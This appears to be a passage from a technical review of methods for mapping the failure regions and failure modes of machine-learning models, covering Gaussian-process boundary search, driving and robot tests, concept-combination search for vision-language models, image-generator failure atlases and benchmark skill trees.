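Another test used a network that steers a simulated car. The clearest failure regions were those in which the car drove near the edge of its lane and either kept changing its steering or met a very sharp bend. But failure was defined as leaving the lane, so a car near the edge has almost failed already. When both axes described only the road (the number of turns and the sharpest bend), no region had a high failure rate.

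*TopoMap* (2025) clusters embeddings into regions instead of using hand-picked axes. Like other clustering methods, it can separate only inputs that the embedding separates.

### Estimating the boundary

Another way to run fewer tests is to predict most of the results. A *Gaussian process* predicts the outcome at an untested point from the outcomes at nearby tested points, and gives an uncertainty that grows with the distance from them. Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2010), in *Sequential design of computer experiments*, used such predictions to choose the runs of a computationally intensive simulation that would most improve the estimate of its probability of failure. *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2024) describes a related search for the *failure contour*, the set of points at which a simulation's output equals the failure threshold.

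Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, need only a yes or no from each test. Their program chooses three tests per round and then updates its predictions:

- one where the prediction is most uncertain
- one near the predicted edge of a failure region
- one inside a predicted failure region, chosen at random in proportion to how often each condition occurs in use

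For the second test, it looks for the largest value of

*f̂*(1 − *f̂*) + 0.1*σ̂*

where *f̂* is the predicted probability of failure and *σ̂* its uncertainty. The first term is 0.25 at the edge, where *f̂* is 0.5, and only 0.09 where *f̂* is 0.9. Early rounds also favour conditions that are common in use, for both the first and the second test.

On an artificial problem with two separate square failure regions, 999 tests chosen this way estimated the failure probability to within 0.7% of the true value. Four ways of choosing the tests in advance, including a regular grid, were off by 17% to 27%. With only 90 tests, searching the edge alone was off by 94%, because the program kept refining one region and neglected the other. Reducing uncertainty alone was off by 4.4%, and all three together were off by 3.6%. Reducing uncertainty therefore accounts for most of the accuracy, but on its own it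 found failures in only 4% of its tests, compared with 30% for the combination.

These methods assume that the model behaves similarly on nearby inputs. They can miss a failure region narrower than the spacing between tests, and for a fixed number of tests, that spacing grows with each added input dimension. Fitting also becomes slow as tests accumulate, since ten times as many tests take about a thousand times as long to fit.

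### Driving and robots

In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) used a Gaussian process to search for dangerous situations in a simulated highway. The program under test was a conventional planner with no neural network. As they added settings, the search still found the known clusters of failures with 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than a full grid. But one of its stopping rules was to stop after finding an example from every cluster the grid had revealed, and an engineer without the grid couldn't apply that rule.

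The reduction in trials has been smaller on real robots. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that its method needed at least 20% to 40% fewer trials than random testing.

A robot arm provides a real example of a sloping boundary. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, simulated an arm picking up objects, varying eight properties of the task. After 10,000 evenly spread trials, another 10,000 concentrated on settings where the arm succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. From these, Kim fitted the friction at which an object of mass *m* kilograms has an even chance of success:

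μ\*(*m*) = (1.469 + 0.419*m*) / (3.691 − 1.400*m*)

The boundary lies at a friction of 0.56 for a half-kilogram object and 0.82 for a one-kilogram object. An object with a friction of 0.7 is therefore on the safe side at half a kilogram and on the failing side at one, so the failure region depends on both friction and mass. The fitted model's AUC is only 0.78, so the boundary is blurred. The arm followed a hand-written script. Seven learned controllers failed in all 68 other scenarios, which left no boundary to map.

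*Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) maps the failure regions of learned driving models along one axis at a time. In one test, two parked cars left a corridor that narrowed in 12 stages from 3.64 metres to zero. Repeating a run with the same settings could change the result, so the paper defines one boundary as the width at which a model succeeds half the time, and another as the width at which it makes an attempt half the time.

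The models TFv6 and BridgeDrive began to pass cleanly through the corridor at almost the same width, but their failure regions are very different. TFv6 attempted the corridor once it was 2.82 metres wide and passed cleanly from 2.84 metres. BridgeDrive passed cleanly only from 2.90 metres but attempted every width, including the closed corridor, and pushed one parked car up to 55 metres. Stopping is correct below 2.30 metres, the narrowest width that the researchers certified as passable. TFv6 therefore fails roughly between 2.30 and 2.84 metres, mostly by being too cautious, whereas BridgeDrive fails at every width below 2.90 metres.

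The usual driving score, which multiplies route progress by a penalty for collisions and other violations, can hide this. On the impassable widths, a third model, SimLingo, never stopped and averaged 52.2 points, while the models that always stopped averaged 38 to 41.

A boundary may also hold only in the scene where it was measured. SimLingo needed a gap of 3.38 metres between the parked cars but only 2.44 metres between a vending machine and some street barriers, so width alone evidently doesn't determine whether it gets through.

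### Volume and probability

The size of a failure region can mean two things. Let *F* be the region, Ω the whole space and *p* the density with which conditions occur in actual use.

share of the volume = ∫_F d*u* / ∫_Ω d*u*

probability of failure = ∫_F *p*(*u*) d*u*

The size of a failure region can mean either its volume in the space of inputs or the probability that an input falls inside it. Hamdi and Ghanem measure volume, so a chair seen from directly above counts as much as one seen from the front. Bect and colleagues measure probability.

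The volume of a failure region also depends on the scale of the axes. In Kim's tests, friction ranged from 0.05 to 1.2. Values below 0.25 make up 17% of that range on a linear scale but 51% on the logarithmic scale Kim used for sampling. The probability of meeting an object with friction below 0.25 is the same on either scale.

Moss and colleagues applied their method to a neural network that detects runways from an approaching aircraft. They varied the angle of descent from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 tests, or 57%, while the estimated probability of a miss in use was 0.58%. The method aimed two of every three tests at predicted failure regions or their edges, and it favoured approaches that are common in use, so the 57% measures neither the share of the input space where the network fails nor the probability of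 a miss in use. Sampling conditions as often as they occur in use would have produced about six misses in 999 tests.

If an engineer can repair only one of two regions and their failures are equally harmful, the engineer should repair the more probable one, however small its volume. Over 10,000 landings, a region that fills 40% of the space but occurs once causes one miss, while a region that fills 1% of the space but occurs 100 times causes 100 misses.

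The probability of failure depends on the estimate of *p*, and small errors in that estimate can change it greatly when failures occur only in rare conditions. Moss and colleagues assumed that descent angles follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the detector failed at every angle above 4.5 degrees, the probability of failure would be 0.13%. With a standard deviation of 0.7, it would be 1.6%, twelve times as high, for the same detector and failure region. Moss and colleagues recommend estimating the distribution from recorded flights.

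The right *p* also depends on who uses the model. An aircraft that flies every day to an airport with an unusually steep approach would enter that failure region on nearly every landing. An engineer can recalculate the probability for that airport from the existing map, without new tests. But the search concentrated on ordinary approaches, so the map is likely to be least accurate at steep angles. A few more tests at those angles would be worthwhile.

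## Searching combinations of attributes

Mapping failure regions works for a few numerical attributes, but a street scene also has dozens of features that are either present or absent, such as a cyclist, a red light or fog. A model may handle each of them correctly alone but fail when several occur together. Duan and colleagues point out that software testers have long relied on a similar observation, that many faults appear only when a few input settings interact.

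Small effects can add up, as in Alavi's linear model. A model trained to recognise cows might succeed in fog or at dusk but fail in fog at dusk. An engineer who tested fog and dusk separately would not find this failure.

Nobody can test every combination, because 30 yes-or-no attributes form about a billion. HiBug2 can test many combinations quickly because its photos already exist and are tagged. Each combination takes longer to test when an engineer has to generate new pictures and run the target model on them, so a program has to choose which ones to try.

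### Scenes assembled from concepts

*Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a program, Revelio, to test vision-language models that might one day control cars or household robots.

Revelio describes a picture by a *scene graph*, in which objects are points, relations between them are arrows, and properties are labels on the points or arrows. A *concept* is a small piece of this graph, such as a cyclist in front of the car. A *modifier* changes a label on something already in the graph, such as from near to far. The program combines a set of concepts and modifiers by merging the concepts' pieces and then applying the modifiers. Rules exclude sets that make no sense, such as those that place one scene in two towns. A driving simulator then generates scenes that contain everything in the set and are otherwise random.

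For a set of concepts *C*, let

*f*(*C*) = P(the target's answer is wrong on a random scene that contains *C*)

*C* is a failure mode if *f*(*C*) ≥ τ. Chaudhary and colleagues set τ at 60% and estimated *f*(*C*) from five scenes, so a set counts if the target gets at least three of the five wrong. A budget of 1,000 queries therefore covers 200 sets. Each experiment took three to four hours, and at that pace testing every subset of 30 concepts would take about 2,000 years. (Many subsets are impossible, and beam search stops at five concepts. But before removing the impossible ones, there are still 174,436 sets of up to five.)

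In the driving test, the target receives one picture from a car travelling at 15 miles per hour and chooses whether to make an emergency stop, slow down or continue. "Near" obstacles are 2 to 4 metres ahead and "far" ones 15 to 25 metres, so the search can't locate the distance at which the target's answer changes. Fixed rules determine the correct answer. When rules conflict, the more urgent one applies, so an obstacle just ahead overrides a green light.

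The indoor test has 33 concepts, such as a tipped glass or a toddler. An image generator draws the kitchen from written descriptions. A library of rules supplies a question that suits the scene, such as whether a child could get cut, along with the answer.

### Choosing the next set to test

Revelio offers two searches. The simpler one, *beam search*, builds sets up one concept at a time.

1. Test the concepts that can stand alone.
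2. Keep five sets.
3. Extend each of the five by one compatible concept, and test the results.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the sets contain five concepts or the budget runs out.

If the program always kept the five worst sets, it might end up with five near-copies. It therefore picks them one at a time, each time taking the set with the highest value of

*f̃*(*C*) − λ · max ( |*C* ∩ *C*′| / |*C* ∪ *C*′| )

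where *f̃*(*C*) is the measured failure rate and the maximum runs over the sets *C*′ already picked in this round. The fraction, called the Jaccard similarity, is the number of concepts the two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose λ is 1 and the program has already picked {far barrier, fog}. The set {far barrier, rain} fails 80% of the time but shares one concept of three, so it scores 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. The set {cyclist, cone} fails only 60% of the time but shares nothing, so it wins with 0.60.

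Beam search extends only the sets of concepts that survived the previous round. If two concepts cause no errors separately, neither is likely to survive the first round, and the program will probably never try them together.

The other search uses half the budget for beam search and fits a Gaussian process to the results to predict the failure rate of untested sets. It then uses *Thompson sampling* to choose what to test next. The program randomly draws one of the many prediction rules that fit the data so far, tests the set with the highest failure rate under that rule, and refits. Suppose a distant barrier is estimated to add 30 points to the failure rate, give or take 5, and a bus stop 10 points, give or take 20. The bus stop will have the larger effect in about one draw in six, so the program will sometimes test whether its effect is larger than estimated.

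Chaudhary and colleagues say they chose a Gaussian process partly because it can capture non-linear effects. But they measure the similarity of two sets by the number of concepts they share, and with that measure the process can only add up one contribution per concept:

predicted failure rate = *b* + Σ *w*_c, summed over the concepts *c* in the set

An additive model can't learn that two concepts together are worse than the sum of their separate effects. For Gemini 3 Flash, however, a similarity measure that allows interactions found about half as many failure modes in driving (5.5% of the sets tested, against 10.5% for the additive model) and the same share indoors. The additive model has only about 30 numbers to estimate, which is an advantage when there are 100 tested sets to learn from.

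### Which failures held up

Because five scenes is a small sample, Chaudhary and colleagues retested the ten sets with the highest failure rates from each search on 20 new scenes per set. The table shows the share of tested sets that reached the 60% threshold, then the average failure rate of the top ten on retest. "GP" is the Gaussian-process search, and the Gemini 3 Flash results are for its medium thinking setting.

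| Test and target | Found: random | Found: beam | Found: GP | Retest: random | Retest: beam | Retest: GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, Gemini 3 Flash | 1.5% | 6.5% | 10.5% | 48.5% | 78.0% | 96.0% |
| Driving, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.0% | 24.0% | 27.0% | 72.5% | 94.5% | 98.0% |
| Driving, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 48.0% | 60.5% | 88.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Driving, Qwen3-VL | 31.0% | 41.0% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
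| Indoor, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.5% | 13.2% | 4.5% | 18.5% | 51.5% | 75.0% |
| Indoor, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 8.4% | 5.5% | 12.5% | 2.2% | 74.5% |
| Indoor, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 49.0% | 59.0% |
| Indoor, Qwen3-VL | 0.5% | 4.4% | 1.5% | 12.0% | 33.5% | 42.0% |

Most of the driving failures recurred on retest. All eight targets (five models, one of them at four thinking settings) failed at least 94% of the time on the Gaussian process's top ten combinations. Indoors, the average failure rate on beam search's top ten was below the 60% threshold for every target, and the average on the Gaussian process's top ten was above it for only two.

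Chance explains part of this. A set with a true failure rate of 20% produces at least three errors in five scenes about 6% of the time, and the search selects such sets. When the team used ten scenes per set, and therefore tested half as many sets, indoor beam search on Gemini found no failure modes.

Chance can't explain the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6, however. On retest, beam search's top ten sets of concepts failed an average of 2.2% of the time and the Gaussian process's top ten 74.5%, yet the published top fives share four sets, including an upright glass with a standing toddler. With an average of 2.2%, none of beam search's ten sets can have failed more than about 22% of the time. Eight of the Gaussian process's ten failed at least 80% of the time, and those eight must include at least two of the shared sets. The same model therefore gave opposite results on the same concepts. The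 generated pictures or the selected questions may have differed between the retests, or one of the figures may be wrong. Either way, the indoor numbers are not reliable enough to rank the two searches.

Some indoor failures may not be mistakes either. Two authors reviewed 200 indoor pictures, on which the target had given 21 wrong answers. They blamed four on pictures that did not show the intended hazard and seven on a debatable answer key. In those seven, a toddler was near a covered electrical outlet, and the target reported a risk of shock where the key listed none.

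The driving rules are easier to defend because the team checked them against simulated collisions in 200 scenes. But under these rules, overly cautious decisions count as failures just as dangerous ones do. Sonnet's emergency stop for a distant barrier in fog is a failure, and so is Qwen3-VL's decision to drive on towards a dumpster because the light was green.

A long list of failure modes can also describe a single weakness. The top five failure modes that the Gaussian process found for Gemini in driving all contain distant debris in the same simulated town, sometimes with another concept, such as a green light. Unlike PRIME, Revelio doesn't check that every concept in a set is necessary. For Haiku, beam search's top five are all single concepts, including a bus stop and a traffic cone, so no combination was needed to make Haiku fail.

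The failures found for Gemini often affected other models. On the Gaussian process's top ten for driving, four other models failed 76% to 88% of the time, compared with 17% to 45% on random sets. Indoors, the rates were 8.5% to 30.5%, compared with 0.7% to 4.1%. The models may share weaknesses, but a questionable answer key would produce the same pattern. Every model failed at least 65% of the time on a kitchen with an upright glass, a standing toddler and a closed cabinet, because it reported a danger where there was none under the rules.

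Newer models have since succeeded the ones in these tests, so the rates describe a past generation.

### When concepts do not add up

To find out why sets failed, Chaudhary and colleagues added true-or-false statements about the scene to the driving question. Sets that included a nearby obstruction failed 27.0% of the time, as did sets that included approaching an intersection. Gemini correctly recognised the obstruction 97.6% of the time, but recognised that the car was approaching an intersection only 20.9% of the time. An engineer would probably treat the obstruction failures as a problem of judgement and the intersection failures as a problem of perception.

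They then looked at pairs of concepts. If two concepts caused failures independently, the failure rate with both present would be

F(A) + F(B) − F(A) · F(B)

Sets with a nearby obstruction failed 27.0% of the time and sets with a traffic cone 17.3%, so the formula predicts a failure rate of 39.7% for sets with both. The observed rate was only 5.7%. Other pairs failed more often than predicted. Sets with a distant barrier under cloudy skies failed 65.0% of the time, compared with a predicted 49.4%.

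The prediction is too high to serve as a neutral baseline, because F(A) averages over every tested set that contains A, whatever else is in the set. If no concept had any effect and the target failed on 20% of all scenes, the formula would predict 36% for every pair, and every pair would seem to reduce failures. The obstruction and the cone are stronger evidence of a real reduction, since the pair's 5.7% failure rate is lower than the rate for either concept. Perhaps the cone makes it more obvious that the lane is blocked. But the pair's rate is based on two wrong answers in 35, across seven sets, and is one of the most extreme among many pairs, so it may be due to chance.

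Adding a concept can also change the correct answer. A target that always chooses an emergency stop would fail on every scene with only a distant barrier, where the rules require slowing down. Adding an obstruction just ahead of the car makes an emergency stop correct, so the failure rate drops from 100% to 0% although the target's behaviour is the same. Indoors, a new concept can change the question as well. This might explain why sets with a tipped glass and a standing toddler never failed, although their predicted failure rate was 38.9%.

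Duan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only inputs that keep the same correct answer, and by measuring scores instead of failure rates. Adding the separate effects of two changes accounted for most of the joint failures, though the two together usually lowered the score by somewhat less than the sum. They tested mild edits to pictures and questions, not new objects in a street, but the result suggests that adding up separate effects is a reasonable way to begin a search.

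### Searching the prompts for a classifier's test images

Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, tested the same idea on a space small enough to search completely. Their target was a classifier that decides whether a picture shows a dog and is over 99% accurate on standard test photos. They described each test picture by weather, location, time of day, the dog's colour and the viewpoint, which gives

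4 × 7 × 2 × 8 × 3 = 1,344

combinations. Removing impossible ones, such as a sunny night, left 1,032. A text-to-image model drew 50 usable pictures for each, after another model had filtered out those that didn't match their prompt. This took about 200 hours on one graphics processor, or 12 minutes per combination.

With all the results already recorded, they could replay different searches and count how many tests each would have needed. Their own search uses *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits an easily computed prediction to the results so far and uses it to choose the next, more demanding test. The search starts by testing ten random combinations and fitting a linear formula that predicts accuracy from the attributes. It then tests the combination with the most potential to give lower accuracy than any found so far, and refits the formula after each test.

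The search found all 103 combinations in the worst tenth after about 40% of the tests, though the paper elsewhere gives about 300 tests, which would be 29%. Testing in random order would take 1,023 tests on average to find them all. Standard combinatorial testing, which selects tests so that small groups of attribute values appear together, did little better than random order.

A linear formula could not have worked so well if most failures depended on special combinations of attributes. Le Coz and colleagues admit, though, that their search might miss a combination that is hard for reasons unrelated to the other combinations.

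The generator can also cause an interaction between attributes. In one case, prompts for a green dog in the mountains on a rainy night produced mostly cartoons, but the same prompts with snow instead of rain did not. If the classifier fails on the cartoons, an engineer who looks only at accuracy will blame the combination of green, mountains, night and rain.

An engineer with access to a model's internals may be able to predict some interactions without testing the combinations. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models, which represent concepts roughly as directions in a space of internal values. A model can keep two concepts apart when their directions are nearly perpendicular, but concepts with close directions may interfere when both are active. For each direction in a combination, the method averages how closely it aligns with the others. The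 highest average is the combination's score. Higher scores went with more errors on artificial commands such as "jump left twice", questions that require two steps, and facts recalled in other languages. The method can't be applied to models available only through a company's interface, which include most of those that Revelio tested.

### When the target is an image generator

In *FailureAtlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) search for prompts that an image generator fails to draw. Several of them also worked on HiBug2.

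The program searches combinations of 758 things, such as "dog", and 437 attributes, such as "jumping". A language model helped compile the lists and rejected implausible pairs. The program tests each thing alone, then with one attribute, then with two, which gives about 7.36 million possible prompts. It generates 25 pictures for each prompt, and a vision-language model answers multiple-choice questions about the thing and each attribute. The prompt counts as an error slice if fewer than 80% of the answers match it.

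If the prompt "dog" fails, the program skips "jumping dog" and every other longer version, so it reports only the shortest prompts that fail. This assumes that adding attributes never makes a picture easier to draw. Exceptions seem to be rare, though "a red strawberry" may be easier to draw than "a strawberry". In a later check on one generator, over 98% of the longer versions of 1,000 failing prompts failed too. A second model learns from the results which prompts are likely to fail, and the program tests those first, so it finds failures roughly twice as fast.

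The table shows how many of the tested prompts failed for two versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator.

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Thing alone | 162 of 758 (21%) | 91 of 758 (12%) |
| With one attribute | 113,418 of 134,816 (84%) | 108,111 of 150,170 (72%) |
| With two attributes | 133,850 of 303,893 (44%) | 331,740 of 889,487 (37%) |

The totals are 247,430 error slices for the older generator and 439,942 for the newer one. The newer generator passed more of the short prompts, so the program went on to test more of the long ones. Its higher total therefore doesn't mean it is worse.

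Averaging the answers can produce failures like those in the bottom row without any interaction between attributes, even though the program tests a two-attribute prompt only if its shorter versions passed. Suppose a generator always draws a dog, makes it small in 65% of the pictures when the prompt says "small", and makes it red in 65% when the prompt says "red". "Small dog" scores (100 + 65)/2 = 82.5% and passes, and so does "red dog". "Small red dog" scores (100 + 65 + 65)/3 = 76.7% and fails, even though the generator draws each attribute as often as before.

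Real interference between attributes probably exists as well. Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) report in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* that generators that are accurate on single elements become much less accurate when a prompt combines them. Measuring interference in the FailureAtlas results would require comparing how often "small" succeeds with and without "red".

The judge agreed with people on 96% of things but only about 85% of attributes, so some error slices may consist of pictures that the judge misread.

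Chen and colleagues also compared the failures of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a million samples of its training data. The things it failed to draw were rarer in the data on average, but some, such as badminton, were fairly common, so rarity can't be the only cause.

Their search was far more thorough than Revelio's, but it required 11 million pictures for Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone. Someone who needs only a sample of failures can stop much earlier, since it took only about 12,500 tests to find the first 10,000 error slices among the two-attribute prompts.

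### What people still supply

Chaudhary and colleagues say Revelio's main limitation is that people must define its concepts and rules by hand. They argue that writing a few dozen concepts is less work than labelling thousands of test pictures, and that a language model could help. This is a fair answer about effort, but the search can still find only failure modes that combine concepts already on the list.

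A longer list reduces the problem. The list in FailureAtlas covers about 90% of the things and attributes mentioned in two established benchmarks that were not used to build it. But those benchmarks also contain only what people thought to ask for, so the 90% figure does not measure how well the list covers anything else.

The rules for correct answers also limit the search, since it looks for scenes where the target's answers differ from those the rules give. If a rule is wrong, the search will tend to find the scenes it applies to, as it may have done with the covered outlets.

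Even so, a listed concept can lead to an attribute that is not on the list. In Revelio's driving tests, "Town02", one of the two town maps on the list, was among the concepts associated with the most failures in every model. A map is too broad to be a useful attribute, because it combines particular buildings, road widths, colours and much else. Chaudhary and colleagues suspect that the town's visual style makes the models more likely to continue driving. An engineer could look for the features that matter by placing the same obstacles in both towns and comparing the scenes on which a model fails only in Town02.

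## Models that answer open questions

In Revelio's driving test, the target chooses one of three actions, but language models and vision-language models usually answer in their own words. Many earlier methods rely on classes. GEORGE clusters each class separately and Domino compares predicted classes with correct ones, but a question such as "How many cows are behind the fence?" has no class. An engineer can still measure a performance gap on a slice of questions.

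The attribute that causes the failures can also belong to the image, the question or the type of task. If the model miscounts the cows, the fence may hide parts of them, it may have misread the word "behind", or it may count badly in general. "Four", "4" and "there seem to be four" are all correct, so a program can't check an answer just by comparing it with a stored one. Researchers often use a second model to decide whether each answer is right.

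### Grouping misclassified sentences

Text classifiers still have fixed classes, so methods for images carry over with few changes. *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark for finding error slices in text and a method called Edisa. Like Domino, Edisa fits a mixture of overlapping groups. Each group has its own typical sentence embeddings, predicted probabilities and *error distances*. The error distance is *y* − *p*, the correct answer minus the predicted probabilities; InfEmbed uses the same difference. If a classifier gives an ungrammatical sentence a 0.9 probability of being grammatical, the error distance is (−0.9, 0.9). If the probability is 0.55, the error distance is (−0.55, 0.55), so Edisa can separate confident mistakes from narrow ones.

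One classifier's systematic errors included accepting as grammatical three sentences with misused prepositions, such as "It is Kim on whom Sandy relies on", and three with faulty superlatives, such as "That's a most kind answer that I ever heard".

After fitting the groups on labelled sentences, Edisa can flag new sentences that the classifier will probably get wrong. The table shows how many of the flagged sentences the classifier got wrong, averaged over nine datasets. For comparison, "least confident" flags the same number of sentences, choosing those where the classifier's confidence is lowest.

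| Classifier | Edisa | Domino | Least confident | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63% | 51% | 51% | 31% |
| RoBERTa | 57% | 47% | 50% | 32% |
| ELECTRA | 51% | 38% | 47% | 18% |

Edisa did best, but its lead over the simple confidence list shrank from 12 points to 4 as the classifiers improved. On the grammar data, it flagged 38 of 1,043 sentences for BERT, which had misclassified 24 of them. Reversing all 38 answers would fix 24 errors and introduce 14, raising accuracy by about one point.

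To explain a group, the benchmark checks 38 linguistic features, such as negation and sentence length, and reports those that are significantly more common inside the group than outside. In tests with a known feature, Edisa's error slices captured 59% of the affected sentences on average, compared with 54% for Domino. For both methods, only 19% of the sentences in the slices were affected. This figure is hard to interpret because half the sentences in each test set were supposed to be affected, so picking at random should have reached 50%.

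### A tree of skills

Some benchmarks for language models test many skills at once. On one mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, correctly answered 75.1% of the questions about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that apply trigonometry to geometry. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds such differences by arranging the questions in a tree.

1. A language model describes the skill that each question tests, without mentioning the question's specific content.
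2. Another model turns the descriptions into embeddings.
3. K-means splits the questions into clusters, then splits each cluster again, until every question stands alone. The silhouette score decides how many clusters to make at each split.
4. A language model names each branch by summarising the names below it.

The program then searches from the top down for branches where accuracy is significantly below a threshold τ. With τ at 60%, a branch with 49 correct answers out of 100 counts as weak, because a model with a true accuracy of 60% would score that low only about 2% of the time. A branch with 10 correct out of 20 does not count as weak, because the same model would score that low about 24% of the time.

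The program reports a weak branch only if all its sufficiently large sub-branches are weak too. Otherwise it searches the sub-branches, so that it doesn't report "algebra" when only abstract algebra is the problem. This rule can hide a weakness that is spread evenly. Suppose a model gets 52% right throughout a branch of 200 questions that splits into two equal sub-branches. Accuracy on the whole branch is significantly below 60% at the 5% level, but accuracy on each sub-branch is not, because each has only 100 questions. Samples further down are smaller still, so the program may report nothing.

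Zeng and colleagues simulated a model with ten known weaknesses, and EvalTree generally recovered them better than two earlier methods. Listing 20 weaknesses cost about 8 times as much with one of those methods as with EvalTree, and about 20 times as much with the other. Training a model on new questions aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree found raised its mathematics score 2.5 times as much as training on the same number of general mathematics questions.

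The tree depends only on the questions, so one tree can serve many models. But the descriptions leave out each question's content by design, so EvalTree will probably miss a failure caused by a detail, such as an irrelevant number. It also can't find a weakness that the benchmark doesn't test.

### Training a model to ask hard questions

Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, generate new questions instead. They train a *questioner* to write questions about a photo, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. The target answers each question, and a third model, the *verifier*, decides whether the question is valid and whether the answer is correct. Training changes only the questioner.

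The reward for a question is

λ₁ · (*d* + *o*) · *V* · (1 − *C*) − λ₂ · (1 − *V*)

*V* is 1 if the question is valid, meaning that it is grammatical, stands alone, requires the image and has one clear answer. *C* is 1 if the target answers correctly. λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the reward and the penalty. The other two terms keep the questions diverse:

- *d* is 1 minus the question's similarity to the closest earlier question about the same photo that the target got wrong.
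- *o* is 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is how often the question's first two words already appear in a record kept across all photos.

When λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1, the reward is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 for a question that the target answers incorrectly, that has a similarity of 0.7 to an earlier failure, and that begins with "How many", an opening already recorded nine times. For another incorrectly answered question with a similarity of 0.4 and a new opening, the reward would be 0.6 + 1 = 1.6. The reward is 0 for a valid question that the target answers correctly and −1 for an invalid question.

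The training algorithm, GRPO, generates several outputs for the same photo and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If four outputs earn rewards of 1.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the output that earned 0.4 becomes less likely even though it exposed an error.

The main test used 1,000 photos of everyday scenes, and a model with 3 billion parameters served as both questioner and target. ConMe, the best earlier method by failure rate, generates its second round of questions using the target's first answers.

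| Questioner | Valid questions answered wrongly | Skills covered | Variety of openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2% | 109 | 0.30 |
| ConMe | 39.9% | 107 | 0.30 |
| Trained without *d* and *o* | 66.7% | 108 | 0.16 |
| Trained with the full reward | 47.6% | 126 | 0.53 |
| Trained on known failures, then with the full reward | 50.7% | 109 | 0.57 |

Without the diversity terms, the questioner caused the most errors by reusing a few templates. That would suit an attacker, but an engineer learns more from the setup in the fourth row, despite its lower error rate.

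A model lists the skills each question requires, and a program clusters the lists to sort the failures. Reading logos was hard for all three target models, with failure rates of 57%, 49% and 49% for those with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters. The failure rate for spotting fine differences fell from 58% to 44% to 12%. Jain and colleagues attribute such drops to scale, but the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models are almost the same size. The larger of these two belongs to a newer generation, which is a more likely explanation.

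These are failure rates on questions designed to cause errors, so they don't show how often the models misread logos in general. A typical question requires about three skills. For example, answering one question required identifying the traffic light immediately left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. If the target gets this wrong, the failure counts against every skill the question requires, whichever one caused it.

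The failure rates come from Gemini 3 Flash, which was not used in the main training run. This is sensible because a questioner trained on one verifier's decisions may learn to exploit that verifier's mistakes. Five crowdworkers checked each example in a sample, and they agreed with Gemini on 80% of 2,000 decisions about validity and 75% of 1,200 decisions about whether the target had failed. Jain and colleagues call this strong agreement, though if Gemini and the crowdworkers had each called 48% of the answers wrong at random, they would have agreed half the time. The paper also reports that the human study confirmed the advantage of training, so the comparison between methods is more convincing than any single failure.

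*VisionPsy-Nano* (Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar feedback loop without training the questioner. A larger model generates questions for a small one meant for phones, grades its answers and rewrites a list of weaknesses after each round. The next round favours image sources on which the small model has often failed. The loop found hallucinations, needless refusals and garbled arithmetic, none of which were on the researchers' starting list, although all were already known faults of language models.

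### Failures that need both the image and the question

A question may be hard only when paired with a particular image. Duan and colleagues designed VLTest to find such cases. It encodes a photo as a 32 by 32 grid of codes, replaces the 15 most common codes with others and turns the grid back into a picture. It also paraphrases the question, swaps some words and keeps the versions closest in meaning to the original. Filters remove changes that probably alter the correct answer.

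The program tests up to 500 altered images and 500 altered questions separately, then 1,000 image-question pairs. It starts with pairs in which neither the image nor the question caused an error alone. In one case, it changed the shading of some donuts and reworded "What color are the donuts?" as "Which color do these donuts have?"

| Target's answer | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
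| Original image | brown | brown |
| Altered image | brown | yellow |

The "original" image in this comparison has also gone through the encoder, which can itself change small details. All four inputs therefore share any damage it causes.

VLTest found 91 to 197 confirmed joint failures per 1,000 pairs on six models trained for specific tasks, and 112 to 250 on four general-purpose models. Checking each pair as a whole was necessary because in 8.3% of the apparent joint failures, the two changes together had altered the correct answer although neither did so alone. For example, one edit could make a light brown cow slightly darker while the other changed the question "Is the cow brown?" to "Is the cow light brown?"

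VLTest produces individual failures, and people still have to work out what the failures have in common. When two of the researchers sorted 180 of them, 52 involved giving an attribute to the wrong object or a similar confusion, 46 involved spatial relations, and 34 involved counts or words such as "all".

### Easy questions and their close variants

The best current models answer most easy questions correctly, so their failures are harder to find. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions, in 136 families of four, collected by starting from model errors. Each family began with a question that at least one of several earlier models had failed and at least three of four people had solved. The researchers then wrote four close variants of it, which also had to cause a failure, and later dropped one variant. One task is to count the coffee mugs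 without steam in a picture.

The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The stricter score requires four correct attempts at each of the four questions in a family, and there the same models averaged 86%. Each model made six attempts per question, and the score for a question with *c* correct attempts is the chance that four of the six, picked at random, are all correct:

*c*(*c* − 1)(*c* − 2)(*c* − 3) / (6 · 5 · 4 · 3)

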